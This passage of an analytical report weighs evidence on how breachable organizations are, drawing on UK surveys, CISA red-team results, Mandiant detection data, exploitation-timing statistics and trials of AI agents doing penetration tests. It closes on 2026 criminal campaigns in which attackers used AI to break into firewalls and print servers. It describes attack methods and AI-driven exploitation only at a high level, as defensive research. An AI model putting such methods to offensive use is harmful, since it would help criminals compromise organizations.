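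The claim about updates also fits badly with the finding from internet scans that education is slow to fix KEV flaws. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Bitsight scanned institutions worldwide in 2023, including private ones. Still, a university can easily have an update policy on paper and an old server that nobody has updated.

Official reports of ransomware in schools are rare. The UK's data protection regulator received reports of just over 80 ransomware attacks on the education sector in 2024, according to the Department for Education's *Cyber security and the education sector*. There are about 25,600 state schools, colleges and universities, so that is roughly one report per 320 institutions. The true rate is probably higher, since the department says many schools lack the tools to detect an intrusion and some incidents go unreported. In the 2025 survey, 6% of the secondary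 schools that had an attack mentioned ransomware, which would be about 185 secondary schools nationwide. That figure is based on around ten interviews and includes failed attempts.

### Finance, healthcare and local government

| Sector | Board member responsible for security | Any breach or attack | Any cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance or insurance | 54% | 44% | 23% |
| Information and communication | 51% | 63% | 22% |
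| Health or social care | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Retail or wholesale | 20% | 31% | 12% |
| All businesses | 31% | 43% | 19% |

Financial firms take security more seriously than most businesses. In DSIT's survey, 89% said it was a high priority for their senior managers, and 53% had a formal incident response plan, about twice the share for all businesses. They reported about as many attacks as other businesses, which is mildly encouraging because they are attractive targets for thieves. But the sample included only 101 financial firms, and the crime figure for retail is the only one in the table that clearly differs from the average.

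The survey's health figures cover private businesses such as care providers but not the public health service. This is a serious limitation in Britain, where the largest hospitals are public. A third of the private health businesses reported an attack, a smaller share than average. They could be more secure, less attractive to attackers or less likely to notice attacks.

Verizon's data cover hospitals and banks of all kinds but depend heavily on who has to report what. In healthcare, 1,438 of 1,492 incidents (96%) were confirmed breaches, compared with 1,300 of 3,809 (34%) in finance. The gap probably exists because hospitals report incidents mainly when they have lost patient data, while banks also record attacks that took a website offline. It is less likely that hospitals are nearly three times as bad at protecting data once an incident has begun. Verizon warns that reporting rules and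 outside scrutiny affect comparisons between industries.

Data on how attackers got in are slightly more informative. Exploited vulnerabilities accounted for 38% of initial access in manufacturing breaches, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. These are again shares, so a low one could mean that a sector patches well or that it is unusually prone to other methods of entry. But the contrast between education and finance agrees with the scan results, in which insurers and credit unions had fewer listed flaws and fixed them sooner.

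Evidence on local government is thin. The British survey excludes councils, and the scans group them with national agencies. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government victims paid the ransom, the highest share of any sector, compared with 48% of all victims whose data attackers had encrypted. A body that pays often has no usable backups, or can't keep a public service closed while it restores its data. Either problem would make local government an attractive target, but neither is evidence of how hard its systems are to break into.

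### Can small organizations afford to be secure?

Warnings and deadlines won't much help an organization that is badly defended because it can't afford better. Small organizations may be in this position because some security costs don't shrink with size. Watching for alerts around the clock, for example, takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time people once holidays and illness are included. That is 0.1% of the staff at a company of 5,000 and 10% at a company of 50.

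Small firms also lack people who know what to buy. At micro businesses, only 3% of the people responsible for security had an IT job. Most were the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and one owner told DSIT's interviewers about asking the grandchildren for advice. Someone at a small health and social care business said the company was under too much financial strain to spend £18,000 on new computers. A firm like that may keep using an unsupported server until it breaks.

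Money can't fully explain these differences, though. Among businesses without cyber insurance, 39% said they hadn't known it existed, and only 19% said it was too expensive. Security was a low priority at 30% of micro businesses and at none of the large ones. Two-factor authentication often costs nothing extra, yet more than half of micro businesses don't use it. Primary schools are fairly small and not rich, but 89% of them use it, a higher share than among medium-sized businesses. State schools generally have government standards to meet and a written policy, while a corner shop has neither. The schools' weakest area is prompt updates, which require someone to do the work every month as well as a rule.

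Firms can also share the fixed costs by hiring a provider that watches many customers. An outside company handles security for 44% of micro businesses, 64% of small and 70% of medium ones, but only 42% of large ones, which are more likely to have their own staff. Interviewees at smaller organizations valued having someone available at night. But an attacker who breaks into a provider with access to a hundred networks can use that access to reach all of them. Verizon found that third parties, such as service and software suppliers, were involved in 48% of breaches in its latest data, a share 60% higher than the year before.

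A small firm may also have fewer systems exposed to the internet, especially if it keeps everything with a cloud provider that patches the servers. 36% of British businesses have a VPN for staff who connect remotely, and the share is higher among medium and large ones. The majority therefore probably don't have the kind of VPN gateway that attackers have often exploited. This is the best reason to doubt that the 77% of small firms lacking at least one basic control would all fall to an automated attack on edge devices. Moving to the cloud shifts the weak point to the login page, where missing two-factor authentication matters more than missing updates. Some products don't offer two-factor authentication. An interviewee at a medium-sized wholesaler or retailer described pointing out that a new customer database lacked it, but the company adopted the database anyway.

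Large companies can pay for good security, but they have to protect systems they have accumulated over decades. One large manufacturer told DSIT that its machines depend on old software that would fail the Cyber Essentials requirements.

Large companies also have more systems to defend. If each system has an independent 1% chance of having a serious unfixed flaw, a company with 30 systems has a 26% chance of having at least one, and a company with 300 has a 95% chance. A large company could therefore secure each system more carefully than a small one does and still be more likely to have one that lets an intruder in.

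## How far does an attacker get once inside?

Professional testers who get a foothold in a real organization usually go on to take over its network, at least in the few cases with published results. Whether the defenders notice varies much more. An outside scan can measure almost none of the defenses that determine whether an attacker takes over the network or gets noticed.

If an intruder gains control of a laptop at the 400-person manufacturer, how far they get depends on the barriers inside the network, the monitoring, and whether the laptop holds an administrator's password. The monitoring software on individual machines, usually called endpoint detection and response (EDR), may block the intruder's programs or only raise an alert. If it only raises an alert, someone with the authority to disconnect the laptop has to read it.

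These inner defenses can matter more than the gateway. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 companies have a gateway that lets an intruder in. Then 20 companies are taken over if one foothold in ten leads to a takeover, and 180 if nine in ten do. Scans help estimate how many gateways would let an intruder in, but estimating how often a foothold leads to a takeover requires somebody to break in.

### CISA's break-in tests

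CISA breaks into organizations' networks, with their permission, in tests it calls Risk and Vulnerability Assessments. It ran 112 in fiscal year 2021 (CISA, 2022), 121 in 2022 and 143 in 2023 (CISA, 2024), for a total of 376. The 2022 figure comes from *CISA Releases Analysis of FY22 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2023) by WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among US water utilities.

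CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives a percentage for each technique that worked at each stage of an attack. These must be shares of all the successes at that stage, because they add up to about 100%, although CISA calls them success rates across 145 assessments (slightly more than the number in its announcement). Working login details accounted for 41% of successful entries and phishing links for 26%. Exploits against internet-facing software accounted for less than 10%, so prompt patching would have blocked only a small share of these testers' entries.

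The results include neither a takeover rate nor a detection rate. The percentages do allow a rough estimate of how far testers got, because the ones for entry all match whole numbers out of 327. On that basis, 135 of 327 successful entries used working login details. The same arithmetic never gives any technique, at any stage, a count above 145, which suggests that CISA counted each technique at most once per assessment. If so, testers must have reached a stage in at least as many organizations as the count for its most common technique:

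| Stage | Count for the most common technique | Minimum share of 145 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 135 | 93% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 101 | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 77 | 53% |
| Copying data out | 51 | 35% |

This is an inference from rounded figures, and CISA may have included login accounts that organizations gave their testers. The figures for later stages are minimums because they leave out testers who used less common techniques. Even so, testers apparently got beyond the first machine in more than half of these organizations, though that is still short of a takeover.

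CISA runs the tests for federal civilian agencies, high-priority infrastructure operators and selected state, local and tribal bodies. Organizations that agree to a break-in test probably care more about security than those that don't, which would make defenses look better than they are on average. But infrastructure operators often have old equipment, and some may ask for a test because they suspect a problem. The tested organizations are probably harder to take over than small businesses, most of which do no monitoring. The testers were also specialists, so their success shows only what a skilled attacker could do.

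### Five organizations in detail

CISA also runs red-team exercises, in which testers imitate a determined attacker and most of the defenders don't know a test is under way. Four of its reports since 2023 describe exercises at five organizations.

The first was a large organization with a mature security program. CISA's testers kept their access to the network, moved between sites and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones (CISA, 2023). The second was a federal agency, where the testers fully compromised one part of the network but couldn't get from there into the Windows part because they had no working credentials (CISA, 2024). But they had also phished their way into the Windows part, where they found unprotected administrator credentials and took over the whole domain. They then used the agency's connections with its partners to enter another organization's network. The agency's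 defenders noticed nothing during the first phase.

The third, an infrastructure operator, also lost control of its domain. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the operator's staff detected much of the activity on their Linux machines, but only after CISA told them through other channels about the flaw the testers used to get in.

*Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) describes the other two exercises, which took place at the same time and used nearly identical methods. CISA published the results in August. At a government organization, testers sent phishing emails from an internal address, gained control of several workstations, and then reached sensitive systems and cloud services. They could also read the security team's email, and saw that nobody acted on alerts about the testers' activity. Those alerts were rated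 low or medium severity, and the team was also receiving thousands of false alarms, some of them rated higher.

That volume of false alarms is fairly normal. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study in which security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. An organization can therefore own good monitoring software, and truthfully report it in a survey, without getting much protection from it.

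The other organization was a water utility. Three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security team isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the exercise, contacts at the utility gave the testers access to a machine like the ones they had lost. From there, the testers reached sensitive systems and the cloud before defenders caught them again on a machine next to the industrial control network.

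WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's speed to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a larger budget. Staff at the government organization weren't sure who could make the decision. The utility was much weaker against an intruder its staff had missed. It stored some passwords in readable text, some of its accounts had no second login factor, and the testers eventually reached every employee's cloud email. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) adds that neither organization restricted the locations from which software accounts could log in to the cloud, a control CISA's red team has never seen an organization use.

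WaterISAC reports that the testers gained full control of the network in both exercises, so at least four of the five organizations were taken over. But a criminal using the same emails would have taken over the government organization and lost all three footholds at the utility, so the two were not equally weak, even though both count as takeovers.

A criminal could try the utility again. If its staff catch nine footholds in ten, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past them with one foothold and an 88% chance of getting past them at least once with 20 independent footholds. The real chance with 20 is lower because staff would become more alert after the first few, but automation makes the extra attempts cheap.

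Five organizations are too few to estimate a general rate. Even if they were a random sample, four takeovers out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. The organizations also asked for these exercises, and CISA presumably chose to publish the ones with useful lessons.

### How long real intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median intrusion had lasted 14 days when somebody detected it, up from 11 days in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got IT jobs under false pretenses. Cases involving one stealthy piece of espionage software averaged 393 days. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so they can't find out how an intruder who stayed that long got in.

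| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 15% |
| The attackers | 14% | 44% |

Organizations found 52% of the intrusions themselves, up from 43% in 2024. But in 44% of the ransomware cases, the victim learned about the intrusion from the attackers.

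These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and Mandiant investigated. They leave out intruders whom nobody has found, which makes the median too short. They probably also leave out most intrusions that staff end within 20 minutes, because nobody needs to hire an investigator for those. That omission makes the median too long, and it probably makes the share of intrusions that organizations detected themselves too low. Nobody can correct for these omissions without knowing how many intrusions of each kind took place.

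Fast detection matters more as attackers get faster. In 2022, when one criminal group broke into a network and passed its access to another, the median time before the handoff was more than eight hours. In 2025 it was 22 seconds, which Mandiant attributes to groups now arranging the transfer in advance. If a security team puts off a minor alert for a few hours, a ransomware gang may already be at work by the time the team looks at it. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take over the AI Security Institute's simulated network, and an intrusion that went undetected for 14 days would give an attacker about 22 times as long. An attacker that fast might also set off more alarms, but this only helps if someone responds to them.

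### AI agents on real systems

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared the flaws that ten professionals and several AI agents found in a large university's computer science network in ten hours. The network had about 8,000 machines, and the university scanned it monthly and enforced strict patching. The professionals and agents all started with an ordinary student's access.

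All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system. The best version of ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents the researchers designed, submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid. It outscored nine of the ten professionals on a scale that combined the severity and technical difficulty of the findings. That version cost $59 an hour, almost exactly what the researchers say a professional costs. A version that used only GPT-5 cost $18 an hour and outscored half of the professionals, but just 55% of its findings were valid.

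Eight of the professionals found a flaw that gave remote control of a Windows machine, but ARTEMIS missed it because it couldn't use the graphical interface. ARTEMIS also reported some logins as successful when they had failed. However, it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its login page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so its main difficulty was recognizing where to look. The models it used date from 2025, and a current model would probably miss less.

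The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues also counted separate flaws, so they report no takeover rate. But their results suggest that a network with good patching habits can still have many openings for someone who already has a login.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month-long trial in 2026 in which frontier models examined published source code at nine government organizations. The models and their operators reported 407 findings for £13,000 of computing, or about £32 each. Some of the weaknesses would have let an outsider bypass a login, read data or run commands on a government system. Departments had already protected against some of these in other ways, and they fixed all the critical ones. The trial is evidence that AI can find flaws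 in public-sector software cheaply. But the models did not examine live networks, so the trial did not test whether an intruder could move through a department or whether anyone would notice. The centre plans a second phase that will include unpublished government code.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* comes closer to a test of internal defenses. AISI let several models attack a working copy of its own cloud research platform, starting with the access of an ordinary researcher. The copy had the same defenses and monitoring as the real platform but no real data. One model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five steps, for less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

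A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't describe anyone trying to stop the agents, so this tested detection but not response. A government body that specializes in AI hacking should have a better-defended cloud than most, so the result is worrying for others, although it comes from a single organization.

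### Can better endpoint protection stop an automated attacker?

Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing program. They used NodeZero to attack a practice network of eight machines protected by Microsoft's EDR product. After a first attack, an AI model chose protective settings to switch on, and NodeZero attacked again. They ran eight such trials, four with each of two AI models.

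Before the changes, the product prevented 0% to 3.2% of recorded attack events. Afterward, the share rose in three trials, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The largest rise was from 2.6% to 15.4%. Most trials ended with the same three settings switched on, so it isn't obvious why they would have helped in some trials and not others.

Much of the variation came from the product's automatic response system, which can cut off accounts it flags as suspicious. This system made most of the blocks in seven of the eight trials. It blocked 111 actions on May 18 and 991 two days later, in a test with the same starting configuration. The experiment therefore can't show how much protection the extra settings gave. An organization that tested its defenses only once that week could have reached a very different conclusion by testing two days later.

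In several early runs, the automatic system isolated machines and cut off accounts so aggressively that NodeZero achieved almost nothing. The researchers later cleared the accumulated alerts between runs to get comparable results, which removed some of the history that had triggered such strong responses. A real company wouldn't normally clear its alerts this way, so its protection might work better than in the later trials.

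The product was much more consistent at detection than at prevention. It detected at least 86% of recorded events in every test that Prinos and Brush compared, including those where it blocked almost nothing. In this small laboratory, as at the government organization that CISA tested, someone would have had to act on the alerts to stop the attack.

### How few organizations have been measured

CISA's 376 assessments amount to about one for every 3,700 organizations that Bitsight scanned from outside in 2023. Internal tests are rare even among infrastructure operators. CISA's external scanning service included 7,791 operators (Smith, 2025, *New CISA Report Reveals Improved Cybersecurity Across CI Sector*), more than 50 times as many as CISA tested internally in fiscal year 2023. Many companies also pay for private penetration tests, but they seldom publish the results. Probably well under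 0.1% of organizations therefore have a public record of what an intruder could do inside, and most of those are represented only in CISA's totals.

The organizations tested are also very unlike the typical one. CISA tests government bodies and infrastructure operators, and the AI studies used a research university and the institute's own cloud. None of the detailed cases resembles a firm with fewer than 50 staff, the size of nearly all British businesses. Such a firm is less likely to notice an intruder. But if it keeps everything in a cloud service, it may have no internal network to take over, in which case a domain takeover rate from a federal agency doesn't apply to it.

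A random sample of a few hundred ordinary organizations, each tested from the same kind of foothold, would be much more informative than the existing evidence. But CISA ended six free assessments for infrastructure operators in September 2026 because of its workload, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*.

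## How fast do attackers exploit new flaws, and what does AI change?

When attackers exploit a new flaw, the first known attack now comes about a week before the patch, on average. But they have exploited only about 2% of all published flaws. In 2026 they have been exploiting more flaws soon after disclosure than they did in 2025, and AI is a likely but unproven reason.

### How the average fell below zero

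Time to exploit is the interval between the release of a flaw's patch and the first known attack that uses the flaw. It is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant has published the mean for exploited flaws several times:

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

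The first two figures appear in SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, and the last two in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Zero-days pull the mean below zero, because attackers use them before a patch exists. Of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 that Mandiant analyzed, 97 were zero-days and 41 were "n-days", which attackers first used after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Suppose attackers first use six flaws 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 days after the patch, and four others 10, 20, 60 and 100 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 7.5 days, and for six of the ten flaws owners had at least five days to install the update before attacks began.

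A few extreme cases can move a mean like this. If attackers had secretly used one flaw for a year before its patch, that flaw would lower the mean of 138 flaws by 2.6 days. Two or three such cases would be enough to lower the mean from −1 to −7 days.

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Because the number did not rise steadily, the fall from 5 days to −7 is probably due more to attackers secretly using some flaws for longer, or attacking sooner after a patch, than to a surge in zero-days. Investigators may also have become better at spotting attacks that came before the patch.

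Even when a flaw's time to exploit is negative, some organizations can patch it before they are attacked. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the July 2025 patch, and three more groups started using it afterward. An organization that the first two groups didn't attack could have protected itself from the other three by patching promptly.

Mandiant's 2023 analysis also covered only flaws disclosed that year, so it leaves out flaws that attackers don't exploit until years later. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) includes them because it sorts flaws by when evidence of an attack appeared. VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, lists many more of them than CISA's KEV catalog does. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws.

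| First evidence of an attack, counted from the CVE's publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years after | 26% | 19% |

VulnCheck's median was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Mandiant's mean of −7 days is compatible with VulnCheck's median of 80 because the two companies count from different events and cover different flaws. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2026 list are in website software, much of it WordPress add-ons.

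### Why attackers ignore most flaws

In 2021, CISA put the share of flaws ever exploited at under 4%. The best current estimate, based on VulnCheck's data, is about 2%. The company divides the number of newly exploited flaws, whatever their age, by the number of newly published ones. That ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and was 1.4% in the first half of 2026. It fell because publication grew by 45% in six months and exploitation by only 10%. Attackers will exploit some of the new flaws later, so 1.4% is probably too low as a lifetime share. The 2% estimate relies on the ratio over several years, which should come close to the lifetime share. The true figure could be nearer 4%, since some attacks go unnoticed.

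One explanation for why most flaws go unexploited is that attackers don't have time to write exploits for them. If so, AI could bring thousands more into use. The other explanation is that most of these flaws aren't worth using, because few organizations run the software, the attacker needs a login first, or an easier way in already exists, such as a method that works on 50,000 gateways.

The evidence mostly favors the second explanation. Mandiant found no known attacks on 72% of the 2023 flaws that had a public exploit. In 2025, VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 of that year's flaws but listed only about 420 as exploited. Even if all 420 had a public exploit, attackers had not used 96% of the flaws that had exploits. Many of the exploits were AI-generated, and some didn't work, but if only a quarter of the 10,480 flaws had a working exploit, at least 84% of those would still be unused.

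Some flaws take attackers longer to use because they are harder to exploit. Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023. One, in a WordPress payment add-on, was simple to exploit, and criminals soon used it in automated attacks. The other, in Fortinet's VPN software, got immediate publicity and public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to get past several layers of protection on the targeted devices. The trade outlet CPO Magazine gives both difficulty and low value as reasons for delay.

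The two explanations overlap, because whether a flaw is worth exploiting depends on how much work it takes. A flaw that would earn a criminal $5,000 doesn't justify a month of a specialist's time, but it might justify $200 of computing. AI should therefore lead attackers to exploit flaws that are valuable but laborious, and make little difference to flaws that would gain them nothing.

AI seems to have made work related to writing exploits cheap, judging by the available prices. The British government's source code trial cost about £32 per finding, and GPT-6.2 Astra's takeovers of the AI Security Institute's simulated network cost a median of $168. Neither figure includes the cost of turning a public advisory into an exploit that works reliably on strangers' systems. An AI-written exploit that fails half the time may be good enough for a criminal with thousands of targets but useless to a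 spy who gets one attempt.

### What changed in 2026

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, concluded that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are found and exploited. According to Mascellino's (2026) article on the report, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers used an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025.

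Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, so n-days, flaws that already had a patch, must have risen from about 2.5 a month to 7 and made up most of the growth. August had 22 zero-days, and without that month the 2026 average would be about 9. Google suggested that attackers may be using AI to study patches and demonstration code, which would speed up attacks on n-days.

That is an inference from totals, and a simpler explanation for part of the rise is that more flaws are becoming public. If twice as many become public and attackers exploit the same share of them, the number of exploited flaws doubles without any change in how attackers work. AI would still be partly responsible, because researchers use it to find flaws.

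If n-days keep growing faster than zero-days, Mandiant's mean could rise again, because every attack that comes after a patch enters the mean as a positive number of days. That rise would look like an improvement, even though organizations that patch slowly would be at greater risk.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) calls AI's impact "real but modest" and finds that the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication held steady at about 200, in line with 2024 and 2025. But that total combines two groups that moved in opposite directions. Attackers used 75 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025, nearly double the rate. Attacks on or before the day of publication became slightly less frequent. This agrees with Google's finding that the growth is in flaws that are already public, although a few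 busy campaigns against WordPress add-ons could have produced some of that growth.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which Garrity considered close to the 1.4% for all flaws. The comparison is not quite fair, since the 1.4% includes old flaws that attackers first used in 2026. Of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in the half-year, attackers used about 200 within a month, or only 0.6%. AI-found flaws may be about twice as likely to be attacked as others of a similar age, but the evidence is weak because there are only 14 cases and it is not known how long each flaw had been public.

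Google's data give a reason this might be true. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had found let an attacker run commands on a system remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk, compared with 28% of the rest. Only about 3% of either group ranked higher. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their AI agents at important software.

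Neither set of figures measures how much attackers use AI. The 1.3% depends on who found a flaw, and an attacker can use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found. The figure is also too early to be reassuring about AI discovery, because attackers can't work from advisories that haven't been published. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws with Claude, but VulnCheck could trace only 126 to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those.

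A case from early 2026 shows how discovery by defenders can help attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software without human direction. Within four days of the public disclosure, one group was using the flaw in attacks, and within seven days five more groups were too. Google regards such cases as an early indicator, not an established trend.

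### How many breaches begin with an exploit

In Verizon's 2026 report, 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making exploits the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Stolen credentials lost a few percentage points to a new category for attackers who trick staff with an invented story, but credentials would have been well behind exploits even under the old categories.

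Verizon attributed the change mainly to organizations falling behind on patching. Its data cover November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. Verizon expects AI to make the problem worse. Mandiant's investigators found a nearly identical share for 2025, 32%, but in their cases exploits had already been the most common way in for six years running. Kutscher (2026) wrote in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI".

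The 31% is therefore best used as a baseline from before most of AI's effect. If AI doubled the number of breaches that begin with an exploit and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 31%, and 47% of all breaches would begin with an exploit.

### Speed, reach and follow-up

Modest help from automation could let attackers exploit flaws sooner, let one operator attack more targets, and make the work inside a network take little enough effort to be worth doing at small organizations.

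The increase in n-days in both Google's and VulnCheck's data supports the idea that exploits are arriving sooner. The BeyondTrust case is also consistent with this, but the public evidence indicates only that AI found the flaw, not that the attackers used AI to exploit it.

Counts of exploited flaws don't measure reach, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it on ten organizations or 10,000. Verizon found attackers using AI to carry out well-documented techniques and scale them up. Google reported the first attacker it had identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented this by discovering it first. The case is evidence that criminals want both speed and reach, but not that they have achieved them. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop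 defense* (2026) announced a shift toward autonomous attacks, but the post also promoted Google's defensive product. The mass attacks of 2026 are much better evidence of reach, because investigators could count the victims.

Direct evidence is scarcest for follow-up. Mandiant investigated a case involving QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that checks whether a victim's machine has AI tools and, if so, uses them to search for configuration files. This shows that attackers have automated a small part of the work with AI, but Mandiant did not measure how much labor it saved.

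Cheap follow-up after a break-in could still matter a great deal to small firms. Suppose a criminal has a foothold at a ten-person company that has a 10% chance of paying a $10,000 ransom, so the expected income is $1,000. If taking over the network requires two days of a specialist's time at $800 a day, the criminal loses $600 on average and will probably look for a richer victim. If an AI agent can do it for $168, the criminal gains $832 on average.

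### Attackers were fast before AI agents

Professional attackers were already faster than most defenders before AI agents could exploit flaws. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, examined 50 of the most notable flaws and attacks of 2022. Attackers had used 56% of the flaws within seven days of disclosure, and the median time was one day. For an organization that takes 43 days to install an update, it makes little difference whether the exploit arrives after a day or an hour.

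In the earlier VPN example, 70% of gateways have diligent owners, who patch with a half-life of 10 days, and 30% have slow owners, with a half-life of 300 days. If an exploit arrives 63 days after the patch, 27% of the gateways are still vulnerable. The share rises to 79% if it arrives after 5 days and 100% if it is ready on the day of the patch. On these assumptions, most of the increase in vulnerable gateways from faster exploits had happened by 2023, when Mandiant's mean time to exploit reached 5 days.

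The objection is stronger for famous flaws than for others. Rapid7 chose its 50 flaws because they were notable, and attackers usually exploit notable flaws quickly. But more than 60% of the flaws on VulnCheck's 2026 list had no known attack until over a month after publication. If AI moved an exploit from day 80 to day 8, 70% of gateways would still be vulnerable when the exploit appeared, instead of 25%.

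Almost all of that increase would come from the diligent owners. On day 8, 57% of them are still vulnerable, but by day 80 fewer than 1% are. Among the slow owners, the share falls only from 98% to 83%. Faster exploits therefore add danger mainly for organizations that patch within a few weeks. Organizations that leave updates for months were already open to attack, and many have escaped because attackers either didn't try or didn't think following up was worth the effort. If attackers could reach more targets and follow up with less effort, fewer of these organizations would escape.

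## Who fell to the AI-assisted mass attacks of 2026?

In two campaigns in 2026, attackers who relied heavily on AI broke into more than 600 firewalls and 440 print servers. The victims had all left a management page or a server open to the internet. The print-server attacker is known to have taken over only 12 organizations, but had not yet followed up on every break-in.

These campaigns come closer than any grading scheme to measuring how hard organizations are to breach. In each, one attacker tried much the same method on hundreds of organizations without picking them individually, so differences in outcome were probably due largely to differences in defenses.

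### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

Between January 11 and February 18, a Russian-speaking attacker got into FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money, searched for firewalls with a management page that anyone could reach and then tried commonly reused passwords. The breached firewalls had weak passwords and required no second login factor.

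AWS saw no use of any flaw in the firewalls themselves, so patching statistics would have missed this weakness completely.

AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the programs used in them. Once, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan to reach more of its machines. AWS thinks a campaign this large would previously have required a bigger and more skilled team.

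The attacker took over the internal networks of multiple organizations and tried to get into their backup systems, which is often preparation for ransomware. AWS doesn't say how many organizations were taken over, so the takeover rate for this campaign is unknown.

Patching did help once the attacker was inside. According to the attacker's own notes, attempts repeatedly failed because the targeted program was up to date, the necessary connection was closed or the flaw didn't exist on that operating system. After compromising one organization's firewall, the attacker concluded that the most important systems there were "well-protected". When simple methods failed, the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

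The organizations that the attacker abandoned were harder to break into than the other available targets, but they may not have needed very good defenses for that. According to AWS, the attacker also couldn't fix a failed exploit or improvise when a plan went wrong.

The January total of 600 FortiGates seems to have depended mostly on what the attacker tried, rather than on how many devices were badly protected. The FortiBleed attackers, who also relied on passwords, had working ones for about 74,000 devices by June, more than 100 times as many, although the two groups used different password lists and may not have tried the same login pages. The January total is also uncertain. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reported that the attacker's logs show one run that processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. These figures don't give a meaningful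 success rate (600 out of 2,516 would be 24%), because the attacker already had a firewall configuration file for each target in that run.

The number of organizations is also unknown. AWS found clusters of devices that appeared to belong to one large network or to a company that manages firewalls for its customers.

### AI agents against print servers

PaperCut makes software that tracks and charges for printing, and many schools and universities use it. On August 27, the company warned customers that attackers were exploiting its server software. Two flaws together let anyone who could reach a PaperCut server run commands on it without logging in. The security company Huntress saw an attack on one of its customers on August 26, according to its *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026).

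GreyNoise (2026) reconstructed the largest known campaign against these flaws. On the afternoon of August 31, four days after the warning, an attacker who probably spoke Russian started from an empty workspace. AI agents running on a DeepSeek model compared the software before and after the patch, developed exploits and tested them in a small practice network. Just under four hours after starting, the agents were running commands on a real server in Australia.

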